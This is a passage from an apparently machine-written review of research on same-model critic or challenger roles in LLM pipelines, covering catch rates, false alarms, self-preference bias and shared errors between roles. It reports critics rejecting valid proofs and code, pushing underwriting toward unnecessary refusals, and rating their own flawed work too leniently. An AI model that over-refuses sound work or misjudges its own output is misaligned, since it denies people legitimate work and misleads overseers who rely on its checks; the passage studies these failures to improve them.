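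According to Roy and Singh, the critic caught 87% of genuine issues, 12% of its flags were false, and 91% of corrections succeeded. These rates are per issue, so they don't translate directly into catch and false-alarm rates for whole drafts. The critic flagged 45% of all cases, or about 225, but the agent's decision was wrong in only about 40. It must have flagged at least 185 of the 460 drafts with the right decision, about 40%. Most of those flags concerned real faults in the supporting text, such as a missing risk factor. The underwriters judged that about 5% of cases had false alarms. An underwriter would therefore learn little from a flag alone about whether a decision was wrong.

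The published statistics also allow a rough estimate of how many decisions changed. The agent alone got about 40 decisions wrong, and the agent with the critic about 20. Roy and Singh report p = 0.003 from McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where one version was right and the other wrong. A net gain of 20 with that p-value is consistent with about 32 decisions changing from wrong to right and 12 from right to wrong. The critic's own rates give a similar number of corrections, since 87% of 91% of 40 is about 32. If these estimates are right, review corrected about 80% of wrong decisions and made between 2% and 3% of correct ones wrong. Under the earlier condition for a gain, review would stop reducing errors once the agent was right about 97% of the time. Some of these changes may come from random variation between two runs of the agent.

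### Would a neutral second look have done as well?

The underwriting study can't separate the effect of the challenger role from the effect of a second pass, because its only comparison is with an agent that never gets a second pass. A second instance simply asked to check the draft against the documents might also have noticed the menu.

Besides setting a hostile attitude, the critic's prompt has instructions to check every stated fact against the application, look for breaches of the guidelines and logical inconsistencies, and test the decision with at least one hypothetical scenario. The agent's prompt has instructions to cite sources, reason step by step and flag missing or ambiguous information, but none to look for contradictions. In a separate test with 30 deliberately inconsistent applications, the agent alone detected the problem in 13 and the agent with the critic in 27. Adding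 the critic's checks to the agent's own prompt might close part of that gap, as happened in the writing task when Huang and colleagues moved the full requirements into the first prompt.

The instruction to be skeptical can also affect results in a way that has little to do with finding errors. On 20 applications from unfamiliar lines of business, the agent alone expressed uncertainty and deferred to a human in 4 cases, while the agent with the critic did so in all 20. Deferring was right for those applications, but a critic instructed not to approve anything unless it can verify all material claims will push every decision towards caution. In about 3% of the main cases, the system with the critic recommended refusals or conditions that the underwriters thought unnecessary.

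### Counting repairs and damage

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, tested a three-stage pipeline on multiple-choice questions. A planner proposed an answer, an executor solved the problem after seeing that answer, and a critic could change the result. Barrak recorded the answer after every stage, so we can count the errors the critic fixed and the errors it introduced.

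As critic, GPT-4o corrected 5.2% of answers and changed 0.9% from right to wrong. The figures were 2.7% and 0.25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 3.0% and 1.9% for Claude Sonnet 4. These are probably percentages of all answers, not just the wrong ones, because they match whole numbers of answers out of the total each critic handled on one of the three benchmarks. They combine pipelines where the critic reviewed its own model's work with pipelines where it reviewed another model's. Every critic corrected more answers than it made wrong, but Claude's margin was small.

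Barrak also ran all three roles on one model and compared the result with a single call. The table below shows the figures for GPT-4o. The middle column pools the two pipelines in which GPT-4o was the planner.

| Benchmark | One call | Planner's first answer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming questions | 69.3% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| Formal logic | 67.5% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| School and college exams | 43.7% | 59.5% | 77.2% |

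On the programming questions, the pipeline beat a single call by 20 points, but the planner's answer already had the whole gain before any role had checked it. The same is true of the smaller gain in logic. GPT-4o took a median of 0.7 seconds on the single call, so it probably answered without working through the problem, and the planner's prompt may have drawn out more reasoning. The later stages clearly added to the gain only on the exam questions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the three models, the same-model pipeline gained about one point on the exams and in logic, and nothing in programming, where one call was already right 99.2% of the time.

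Barrak concludes that most lasting errors start with the planner. The scoring rule makes this result likely, since it attributes to the planner any wrong first answer that the executor and critic fail to fix. The finding still matters for a same-model pipeline because it means those two roles usually accepted a wrong answer they were given.

Ablations of larger systems show a similar mix of repairs and damage. *An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation* (2026) removed the components of an emotion-recognition system one at a time and tested each version on 480 samples. Removing the critic lowered the overall F-score by half a point, the smallest loss of any component, while removing ordinary software checks lowered it by 0.9 points. Removing the critic also lowered precision (the share of the system's claims that were right) by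 3.0 points but raised recall (the share of true items it found) by 1.6, because the critic had been removing some true claims along with the false ones.

*HeurekaBench* (2026) placed a critic at the end of a biology agent's analysis. With Qwen3-235B, the critic improved weak answers but made strong ones worse, and it meaningfully improved the answers to only seven questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it did so for 16 questions. The gain condition would predict these results.

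### Criticism before the work starts

A challenger can also criticise the plan. In *RocqStar*, Kozyrev, Khramov and colleagues (2026) used one in an agent that writes proofs in Rocq, a language in which a program checks every step. One instance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposes a strategy and defends it, another criticises it, and after two rounds a judge writes the final plan. The system produces four plans this way, scores them, and tries to carry out the two with the highest scores.

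The full system proved 33 of 50 theorems. It proved 28 without the debate and 29 without any plan, so an undebated plan was no better than none. Kozyrev and colleagues describe the debate's effect as a 20% relative improvement, and as nearly double the success rate on complex theorems. That is five more theorems overall, and four instead of two among the 12 complex ones, which could be due to chance. The full system also made four plans and picked two, while the version without debate made only one, so some of the five extra theorems may come from having a second plan to try.

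Another critic in the same system made a larger difference. After five failed attempts at a proof, this critic looks for departures from the plan, the system retrieves proofs of similar theorems, and another instance revises the plan. Without this step the system proved 24 theorems, nine fewer than with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the agent system proved 26, so debating the plan was not enough to beat the model alone. The more useful critic ran on a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and could use the checker's error messages and the retrieved proofs. The result is therefore weak evidence that a challenger would help if it shared the investigator's weights and saw only the draft.

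A model can still criticize its own plans well when the rules are exact. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) used Blocksworld, a puzzle that involves rearranging stacks of blocks by legal moves. The model wrote a plan, judged it, and tried again if it found a fault. Success rose from 56% on the first attempt to 80% after ten further rounds. Replacing plans at random would have left the rate near 56%, so the criticism must have contained information about the errors. When the model judged each plan five times and took a majority vote, success reached 85%, but this took more than twice as many calls.

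Blocksworld is close to an ideal case for a challenger, because whether a move is legal depends only on the positions of the blocks.

### The advantage of speaking last

A challenger normally speaks after the investigator, which can give its objection more weight than it deserves. In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied "role allocation", meaning the order in which the instances' answers appear. All the instances had the same prompt, so the experiment tested the effect of position rather than personas.

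Ten instances of a language model answered a question and then read each other's answers. When the experimenters used the answer key to put the correct answers last, accuracy after the debate rose by up to 24 points. The effect was largest in small models. GPT-4o-mini gained three to four points on logic and geometry and nothing in mathematics. Later answers had more influence whether they were right or wrong. On three selected questions, about 20 opposing answers placed after 40 others were enough to change the outcome half the time.

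In practice, nobody knows the correct answer in advance, so Zhang, Liu and colleagues also tried putting the answer with the most support last. This helped by up to 9.6 points, but usually by much less. The ordering also gives the majority a further advantage, which is unhelpful if the majority shares a misconception.

An adjudicator that reads a draft and then an objection may have the same bias towards the objection. If so, a pipeline would reopen too many correct drafts. Letting the investigator reply last could instead lead it to accept too many incorrect ones. A designer can easily test for this by presenting the same two texts in both orders and seeing whether the verdict changes.

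A model's confidence is only a limited guide to which of its objections to trust. Keramati and colleagues recorded the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini assigned to its own words while its Constructor and Auditor argued about essay marks, and had another model rate the reasoning. Confidence correlated with the quality of the reasoning more strongly for the Constructor (an average correlation of 0.34) than for the Auditor (0.18). It also identified serious failures, such as invented evidence, better for the Constructor (0.80) than for the Auditor (0.63), on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These last two scores are somewhat inflated, because they come from the best of many ways of summarising the probabilities. A rule that discards the challenger's least confident objections would therefore discard many good ones. The published results do not include the accuracy of the final marks,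 so they do not show whether the Auditor improved them.

### The wording, the fresh context or the extra call

Adding a challenger normally changes three things at once: the pipeline makes another model call, the new instance has a fresh context, and its prompt gives it the role of critic. The experiments only partly separate the effects of these changes.

Extra calls by themselves seem to do little. On LiveCodeBench, one more call to review the program and another to revise it left the pass rate at 77%. In Song's experiment on finding errors, a second review in the original session was, if anything, worse than a single review.

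The evidence for a fresh context is a little better. Each of Song's documents and programs contained five planted errors. A review in a fresh session and a single review in the original session both found about 1.4 of them on average, but the fresh review raised fewer points that matched no planted error (3.1, compared with 4.2). The benefit of a fresh context, if real, may therefore be fewer false alarms rather than more errors found. But the overall difference was not significant, and the reviewers in fresh sessions wrote in English, while the others wrote in Korean, the language of the documents.

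A fresh reviewer that also received the original request found only 1.1 errors per item. Song suggests that even this little context may anchor the reviewer, but the gain from withholding the request fell just short of statistical significance.

As for the wording, it helps to distinguish a persona from a procedure. "You are a skeptical expert" is a persona. "Cite the line that contradicts the claim" is a procedure. Experiments on personas have mostly given them to the instance that answers the question, with mixed results:

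- *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) tested 12 personas, including a critic. Expert personas lowered accuracy in all four subject areas of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and shorter ones did less damage. On open-ended tasks they improved five of eight categories, with the largest gains in extracting information and in science.
- *Principled Personas* (2025) is more favourable. Expert personas often improved performance across its tasks, though some tasks got worse.
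- *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) put 1,140 open questions to GPT-4o mini in 38 expert roles. It warns that a persona can add depth of expertise and reduce clarity at the same time, so that an average score hides both effects.

A persona reliably changes how an answer reads, but it less reliably changes whether the answer is right. None of this evidence directly tests a challenger, which judges another instance's answer. A skeptical persona might still make the challenger object more often, which would lead it to catch more errors and raise more false alarms.

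Procedures have stronger support. The pull-request experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of the prompt, because it changed only the instructions and kept the roles and their connections the same. F1 rose by 0.076. Moving from one reviewer to two, or to the three reviewers and meta-reviewer of MARS, changed F1 by less than 0.01. But adding to a prompt does not always help. In Blocksworld, the success rate was 79.7% when the model was given eight worked examples of criticism and 79.5% without them.

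To settle whether the adversarial role helps, an experiment could give the same drafts and documents to three fresh instances with the same token budget. The first would get a neutral request to check the draft, the second would get the same request with a hostile persona, and the third would get the neutral request with the evidence rule. The underwriting cases would suit this test because they already have expert decisions and a measured baseline. If the neutral checker also raised accuracy to 96%, the adversarial role would have added no accuracy beyond that of a second reading.

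## Tests with known errors: what a same-model challenger finds and what it invents

In the underwriting study, experts had agreed on the right decision for every application. A working pipeline has no answer key, so when its challenger approves a draft, nobody can tell whether the draft was correct or the challenger missed something. Researchers measure catch rates and false alarms by planting errors in correct work or collecting work that experts have found to be wrong.

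### How the tests work

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. A language model edited equations, numbers, citations or other statements in the source files. The errors ranged from subtle, such as a flipped sign in a minor term, to blatant, such as percentages that add up to more than 100. Each paper had three altered copies, usually with four errors apiece, and one clean copy. They used the altered copies to measure how many errors a reviewer caught and the clean copies to measure how often it raised false alarms.

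A high score for catching errors is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the system's other comments are wrong. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of them. It made 512 comments in all, and nobody checked whether the rest were right. The systems that caught more errors generally made more comments.

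Detecting, diagnosing and repairing errors also need separate scores. *CRITICTOOL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that call outside software on all three. Each item stops partway through a task, at a step that is either correct or contains an error such as a wrong tool or a wrong parameter. The model has to judge whether the step is correct, name the type of any error and supply a better call. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82% on detecting errors but 56% on naming them. GPT-4o scored 79% and 70%, and chose the right tool 86% of the time when correcting a faulty call.

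Some errors in tool use are silent. A call with an invalid parameter usually returns an error message, but a valid call to the wrong tool returns a normal answer, and the models often continued without addressing the mistake. The investigator in the ticket shop made this kind of mistake by taking the start of the outage from the alert instead of the server log. Weaker models also treated correct steps as errors, which Huang, Fang and colleagues call over-reflection. The models are old, but a test of any newer challenger should still include silent errors and correct steps.

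### Leniency towards the model's own text

The first studies of leniency measured which texts models preferred. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models rated their own texts above others that human annotators considered equally good. Models that were better at recognising their own text showed a stronger preference for it.

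Such a preference is hard to distinguish from good judgement. A strong model that always prefers its own answers to a weak model's may be right every time, as *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out. To separate the two, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with verifiable answers. According to a summary in *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), self-preference caused a disproportionate share of bad judgements where the model's own answer was wrong.

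A cleaner design keeps the text fixed and changes only whose text it appears to be. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same wrong answer either in the model's own reply, which the model could then continue, or in the user's message, to which the model wrote a new reply. The blind spot is

1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message).

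For example, on trivial questions such as which letter comes after A, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was in the user's message but 42.7% of the time when the error was in its own reply, a blind spot of 57%. Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, the average blind spot on three sets of problems was 64.5%.

Tsui then added the single word "Wait" after the model's error, which reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. Average accuracy was as follows:

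| Problems | Error in own reply | Same, followed by "Wait" | Error in user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| School mathematics | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| Harder mathematics | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

The models were evidently able to correct many of these errors. In the first column, though, nobody asked them to check anything, and a model could stop writing, so the gap partly measures how rarely models return to a finished answer unprompted. Tsui attributes this to training data. In common sets of example answers, the median example contains no words such as "wait" or "however", while in two large sets of reasoning traces the median counts were 30 and 170. Models trained to reason had little or no blind spot.

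A challenger is always asked for a judgement, so the experiment by Khullar and colleagues is closer to its situation. Models wrote fixes for real software bugs and rated how likely each fix was to be correct. The experiment measured the probability that a randomly chosen fix that passed its tests was rated higher than one that failed. This probability was 0.99 for fixes shown in a fresh context. It fell to 0.92 when the model rated a fix from its own earlier turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the fix in one reply. Ratings of faulty fixes rose more than ratings of good ones.

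The 0.99 is much higher than models score in other tests of error detection, probably partly because of how the bugs were chosen. The drop is more informative than the score itself. In a related test on insecure code, telling a model in a fresh context that it had written the code moved average ratings by no more than about half a point out of ten. The leniency came from where the work appeared in the conversation, so a designer can remove it by pasting the draft into a new context and needn't hide who wrote it.

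Khullar and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 larger reasoning budgets, but the bias did not consistently decline. This is compatible with Tsui's result, because a model may readily correct its own slips while writing and still rate the finished work too highly. The benefit of a fresh context varies by task, and in Song's experiment it was not statistically significant.

### Planted errors and natural ones

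All of Tsui's figures so far come from planted errors, and a pipeline's challenger has to find errors that its own model made. Tsui also took wrong solutions that small models had produced themselves and put them in the user's message. The share of cases in which two of these models reached the right answer depended heavily on where the error came from:

| Source of the error in the user's message | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
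|---|---|---|
| Planted in school mathematics | 65% | 90% |
| Other models' real errors, harder mathematics | 18% | 58% |
| The model's own errors, mixed mathematics | 10% | 6% |

Part of the fall reflects difficulty, because a model's own errors occur on problems it finds hard. But even without the olympiad-level problems, the two models corrected only about 12% of their own errors. Both models are small and dated and had no instruction to look for faults, so the exact figures will not carry over to a current challenger. The fall itself probably will, because one instance of a model is likely to struggle with problems that another instance got wrong.

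Planted errors can also be easier to find for other reasons. The rest of the text was written around the correct version, so a changed number in the abstract conflicts with a table, whereas an author who miscalculates a number will use it consistently. The model that plants the errors may also choose kinds that other models notice readily. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) raises this concern about its own test. Models found nearly everything in Litvak's first set, so Litvak deleted key passages to make the test harder. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), which tests reviewers of hardware designs, likewise reports that artificial bugs hid how often models missed real ones.

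Planted errors can still be hard to find. In *FLAWS* (2025), a set of 713 papers with planted errors that undermine a main claim, GPT-5 located the error within ten guesses only 39.1% of the time. The drawback of natural errors is that nobody knows all of them. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) collected mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake. Even with eight attempts per paper, the verifiers missed roughly 40% of the known errors. They also raised several other objections per paper, some of which may have been real errors that the authors never reported.

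### Catch rates on proofs and papers

The most complete recent figures are for mathematical proofs. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, gave eleven models 888 proofs written by language models, mostly at the level of university and doctoral exams. Experts had marked each proof as valid or invalid and located the fatal errors. A separate model then compared each verifier's explanation with the experts' notes, so the results distinguish a sound objection from a lucky one:

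| Verifier | Valid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 21.1% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

GPT-5.5 gave a wrong or incomplete reason for about a quarter of its correct rejections. Claude Opus 4.8 caught far fewer errors but rarely rejected a valid proof. Which would make the better challenger depends on the investigator. Suppose the investigator is equally likely to act on sound and unsound objections, and that acting on a sound one fixes a wrong draft while acting on an unsound one spoils a correct draft. Under the earlier condition for a gain, GPT-5.5 would then help only if more than about 28% of drafts were wrong, and Claude Opus 4.8 only if more than about 9% were.

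These numbers could be too low or too high for a same-model pipeline. Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which a smaller verifier had wavered, so the cases are harder than average. But the proofs came from various models, and a verifier would probably catch fewer errors if it had written all the proofs itself. Developers have also released stronger models since the test.

Results on scientific papers are in a similar range. Given a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 caught about 60% of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted in astrophysics papers and 64% of those in machine learning papers. Omissions are harder to catch than wrong statements, because nothing on the page looks wrong and the challenger has to work out what should be there. In Litvak's test, all seven errors that no system found were deletions, such as the removal of a statement that the authors had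 reported all their measures and exclusions. Song's fresh same-model reviewer caught 48% of planted factual errors but only 19% of missing functions.

### Faults that are not there

An instance told to find faults tends to report some, whether or not they exist. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Mahmud, 2026) tested twelve recent models on matched pairs of correct and buggy hardware modules. All but one of the models missed at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. Models near the top of that range catch so many bugs partly because they reject so many modules.

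Many of these faults come from excessive strictness rather than pure invention. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, and Kong and colleagues classed 94 of those rejections as over-strict because the model treated a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious gap. *To Err Is Human* (2025) shows a milder form of the problem in published AI papers. Human checkers confirmed 263 of 316 flags (83%) but considered only 86 of those mistakes substantive. An investigator who had to answer all 316 flags would spend most of the time on minor points.

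Asking for more output can make the problem worse. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) asked five models whether programs met their specifications. The models rejected a substantial share of correct programs even when asked only for a verdict, and many more when also asked for explanations and fixes, perhaps because asking for a fix implies that something needs fixing. By contrast, the largest improvement in Mahmud's test came from asking for the reasoning before the verdict. The order may explain the difference, since reasoning can change the verdict only if it comes first.

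An explanation is also weaker than evidence, since a model can explain a fault that does not exist. Mahmud advises teams to treat a reviewer's explanations as claims to verify, especially if the reviewer rejects often. Demanding evidence helped in the pull-request experiment, where the critic had been confirming weak findings, and it also seems to help with proofs. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) compared ordinary prompts with a procedure that strictly checks every deduction. Ordinary prompts led to approvals of flawed proofs and pedantic objections to valid ones. The strict procedure found the fatal flaw in all 10 invalid proofs and passed 8 of the 11 valid ones.

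One of its three false alarms shows the limit of such a rule. The proof divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix, and the stated conditions allowed those entries to be zero. Experts in the field assume they are positive. The objection cited a real gap between the definition and the argument, so only knowledge of this convention would have stopped it, not a demand for evidence.

How often a flag is false also depends on the type of claim. On the clean copies in the test by Zubeldia and colleagues, about 3% of the strongest systems' flags on general issues were false, compared with 30% of mathematics flags in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Skepthical, their own reviewer, tests mathematical and numerical objections with software before reporting them, and only 3% to 4% of its flags were false. That result is partly circular, because the same software module classified mathematics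 flags as true or false. Still, there is good reason to recalculate a challenger's mathematical objections before acting on them.

### Failing to notice and not knowing

A challenger can miss an error because it doesn't check the right step, or because it gets the same fact wrong as the investigator. In the ticket shop, a challenger might have the information that alerts lag behind the first errors but not use it. An instruction to check the source of every time would probably help. But if the model has the database's connection limit as 500 when it is 100, no wording of the role prompt will correct that.

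Many misses are of the first kind. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) searched for prompts that would help the open model GPT-OSS-120B find errors in 140 flawed solutions to olympiad problems. Across twelve prompts that led it to grade in different ways, the model found all but 3 of the errors. In the test by Kong and colleagues, the same model, given a single prompt, rejected only about a third of the invalid proofs for the right reason. This contrast overstates the gain from using more prompts, because the proofs were different and the twelve prompts were selected on the same 140 solutions they were scored on. A pipeline that ran all twelve would also collect the false alarms from each.

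Only 2 of GPT-5.5's 94 failures in writing proofs were structural, such as an incomplete argument, but as a verifier it accepted 25 invalid proofs with structural errors. It presumably can recognize a complete argument, since it seldom leaves its own unfinished, yet it did not apply that ability when checking other proofs.

Prompts also had a large effect on how many errors models caught in scientific papers. Zubeldia and colleagues replaced a one-sentence request with 978 lines of instructions on what to check and how. In machine learning, the share of planted errors caught by Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 44% to 72%, and by Gemini 3.1 Pro from 11% to 51%. When Claude Opus 4.7 ran inside Claude Code with the same tools under both prompts, its catch rate in astrophysics rose from 29% to 61%. With the long prompt, it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts to check the astrophysics papers, compared with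 none under the short prompt. The long prompt set out a procedure, so these results are not evidence that a hostile persona would have the same effect.

Such instructions don't work for all citation errors. With the long prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 58% of misused citations in machine learning but only 18% in astrophysics, about the same as with the short prompt. Zubeldia and colleagues attribute the difference between fields partly to the kinds of error planted and partly to the models' better knowledge of the machine-learning literature. A prompt can tell a model to compare a claim with the paper it cites, but the model can't do this if it neither remembers nor opens the paper.

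To test which kind of failure is more common, a designer can take errors the challenger missed, point a fresh instance to the exact step and ask whether it is correct. If the instance now recognises the error, a better checklist may be enough. The test must also include correct steps, because a model asked about a specific step may assume it is wrong.

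## Measurements of how far roles on one model share their errors

A challenger that judges 80% of claims correctly could catch most of an investigator's errors or hardly any, depending on whether the two are wrong about the same claims. Researchers measure this overlap by having both roles judge the same items and comparing which ones each gets wrong.

### The φ coefficient

Most of these studies report φ (phi), the correlation between two records that contain only "right" and "wrong". It is the same quantity as ρ in the formula for effective voters, so 0 means independent errors and 1 identical ones. Suppose two roles judge 100 claims:

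| | Second role wrong | Second role right |
|---|---|---|
| First role wrong | 12 | 8 |
| First role right | 8 | 72 |

The numerator of φ is the number of claims both got wrong times the number both got right, minus the product of the other two counts (12 × 72 − 8 × 8 = 800). The denominator is the square root of the product of the row and column totals (√(20 × 80 × 20 × 80) = 1,600). This gives a φ of 0.5.

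The calculation also works in reverse. If the roles have error rates p₁ and p₂, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the share of items that both get wrong as

p₁p₂ + φ·√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If each role errs on 20% of items, this comes to 0.04 + 0.16·φ:

| φ | Both wrong | Share of the first role's errors that the second also makes |
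|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.29 | 9% | 43% |
| 0.52 | 12% | 62% |
| 0.86 | 18% | 89% |

At 0.86, the second role is right about only one in nine of the first role's errors.

φ cannot reach 1 unless the two roles have equal error rates. If one role errs on 20% of items and the other on 10%, the maximum is 0.67, so two roles can look more independent just because their accuracy differs. φ also doesn't show why the errors coincide. Hard items raise it even if the roles share no misconception, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for programs.

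### Three roles on GPT-5.5

Ji measured φ for three roles that all ran on GPT-5.5 Chat and judged whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. The 1,950 examples came from six sets: Wikipedia claims (VitaminC and WiCE), scientific claims (SciFact), AI-written text that may contain made-up details (RAGTruth and HaluEval), and Composed, where each example joins four WiCE claims and counts as supported only if all four are. Half of the examples in each set were supported.

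The skeptic looked for contradictions and unsupported parts. The advocate accepted paraphrases and direct inferences. The domain expert checked whether the evidence covered every entity, quantity and relation in the claim. Each role first judged alone, then read the others' arguments and judged again. Ji ran every example in all six speaking orders.

| Dataset | Skeptic and advocate | Skeptic and expert | Advocate and expert |
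|---|---|---|---|
| Composed | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| HaluEval | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| VitaminC | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| RAGTruth | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| SciFact | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| WiCE | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| All six pooled | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.86 |

The advocate and the expert make mostly the same errors. The skeptic's errors overlap less with the advocate's than the expert's do on SciFact and WiCE, which suggests that telling a role to find fault rather than support can change which errors it makes. But the panel counts the majority before it considers the skeptic's veto. On WiCE, where the skeptic was most independent, the advocate and the expert nearly always erred together, and their two votes decided the result.

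The panel accepted only about 4% of the supported claims in Composed. The figure of 0.98 on that set is probably due to every role rejecting almost everything, which makes them all wrong on the same half of the examples. Roles can therefore share errors because of a common tendency, such as excessive strictness, without sharing a factual mistake.

Ji doesn't state whether the roles gave these verdicts before or after reading each other's arguments. If they gave them after, the exchange may account for part of the correlation. Ji also doesn't report each role's accuracy, so the skeptic's lower φ could partly reflect a different error rate.

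The second round seems to have added little. Ji turned each argument into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how far second-round arguments lay from the first-round material. The median distance was 0.068, where 0 means no difference, though 5% of arguments scored above 0.347. Higher confidence did not mean higher accuracy either. Verdicts that a role rated at least 90% certain were right about 58% of the time, compared with 63% for those it rated between 60% and 70%.

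The accuracy results are much weaker evidence than the correlations. Ji compared the panel with a single judge running on GPT-5 mini, a different model, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the roles or the debate. The panel's accuracy ranged from 8.5 points above the judge's on VitaminC to 4.4 points below it on SciFact, and on three datasets the difference could have been due to chance. When Ji compared the panel with a reasoning model instead, the panel scored slightly lower on VitaminC.

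Where the panel's verdict differed from the single judge's, the panel was right 54% of the time on RAGTruth, 50% on Composed and 30% on WiCE, so changing the verdict did not usually correct an error. These percentages are hard to interpret because Ji counts 3,792 changes on RAGTruth, but 500 examples in six orders produce only 3,000 panel verdicts. The count must therefore include something besides final verdicts.

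### Rewriting the skeptic

Ji tested whether the roles share errors because their prompts are poor. An automatic procedure rewrote the role prompts based on the panel's failures and kept the versions that did better. The best of seven alternatives, which began with the skeptic, raised accuracy from 53.3% to 59.2% on 120 new examples and by 5.0 points on a second set of 120.

The gain of seven examples is no longer significant after correcting for the seven alternatives tried, and repeated runs of the original prompts varied by about 3.3 points. In all seven cases, the original panel abstained and the new one gave the right verdict. The new prompt told the skeptic to accept valid paraphrases and to reject unsupported claims instead of abstaining. It therefore changed when the panel gave a verdict, and there is no sign that it helped any role notice something new in the evidence.

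The other 49 examples were wrong under every prompt, including the original. No alternative solved an example that the best one missed, so combining the alternatives could not have helped. In 40 of the 49, the panel rejected a claim that the evidence supported. Perhaps ten of those came from Composed, where the panel rejected almost everything. The rest resemble the over-strict verdicts on valid proofs and would be false alarms in a pipeline. So two challengers on one model can agree that a sound draft is faulty, and an adjudicator could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation.

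Changing what the roles read had about as large an effect as the best rewrite. On WiCE, accuracy was 83.6% when the roles could see the full record of the earlier round and 78.8% when they could not.

### How much a persona separates errors

Ji's skeptic had a different task from the advocate, but most role prompts change less than that. Coburn, Sanner and Silver (2026), in *Social Chain of Thought*, gave instances of the same model the personas of different medical specialists and measured the correlation between their diagnostic errors. Different personas reduced it only slightly. With Qwen-2.5-32B, the correlation was 0.69 for instances with the same persona and 0.65 for instances with different ones. With a Gemma 4 model, it was 0.67 and 0.64.

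Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, compared how prompts and models affect the correlation between agents. They created 20 agents by combining four open models with five styles of reasoning, such as planning first or looking for an analogy. Two agents that worked separately had a baseline correlation of 0.35. Sharing a model added 0.10, and sharing a style added 0.01.

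The first of those effects is less certain than it looks. In the same regression, shared models account for 0.00% of the variation in correlation, which is hard to reconcile with such a large effect unless very few pairs shared a model. The styles were also all ways of answering a question, and none involved attacking an answer. Still, both studies suggest that giving instances different personas would reduce shared error only slightly.

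Song measured the overlap in findings, rather than errors, between two reviews by one model. Of all the distinct findings, 52.2% appeared in both reviews. If the two reviews had the same number of findings, about two thirds of the findings in each also appeared in the other.

### Conversation makes the errors more alike

Huang, Li and colleagues found that communication between agents had the largest effects. A chain, in which each agent reads all the earlier answers before giving its own, raised the correlation by 0.18, and one round of debate raised it by 0.12. When one agent only collected the others' answers, and the others never saw each other's, the correlation rose by about 0.01.

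A pipeline of planner, investigator and challenger is one type of chain. Whether reading earlier answers helps seems to depend on the type of error. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 55% of the agents that had been wrong alone became right in the chain, and 6% of those that had been right became wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the figures were 9% and 32%. An agent can check a calculation it reads, but may find a familiar misconception plausible. These panels mixed four models, so the results don't show how strong the effect would be among copies of one model.

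*Who Convinced Whom?* used copies, and it isolated conversation with a careful control. Three instances of one model answered a question, then revised their answers over three rounds after reading each other's. In the control, three instances revised just as often but saw only their own earlier answers. Llama and Gemma in the table below are, like Qwen, small open models:

| Difference in percentage points | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
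|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, debate compared with a vote on the first answers | +1.2 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| Unanimous wrong answers, debate compared with revising alone | +3.1 | +7.4 | +3.6 |

The accuracy gain for Llama could be due to chance. None of the three gains was measured at equal compute, because the vote used one answer from each instance while the debate used four. The rise in unanimous wrong answers is better evidence, because the control had the same number of rounds.

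The experiment continued for twelve rounds on 600 of the questions. On those where the three instances initially disagreed, the instances that debated were together equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters by the end, and those that revised alone were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10. These figures correspond to correlations of 0.90 to 0.97 after debate and roughly 0.2 to 0.4 without it. The lower correlations understate how much copies share their errors, because they exclude every question on which all three made the same mistake from the start.

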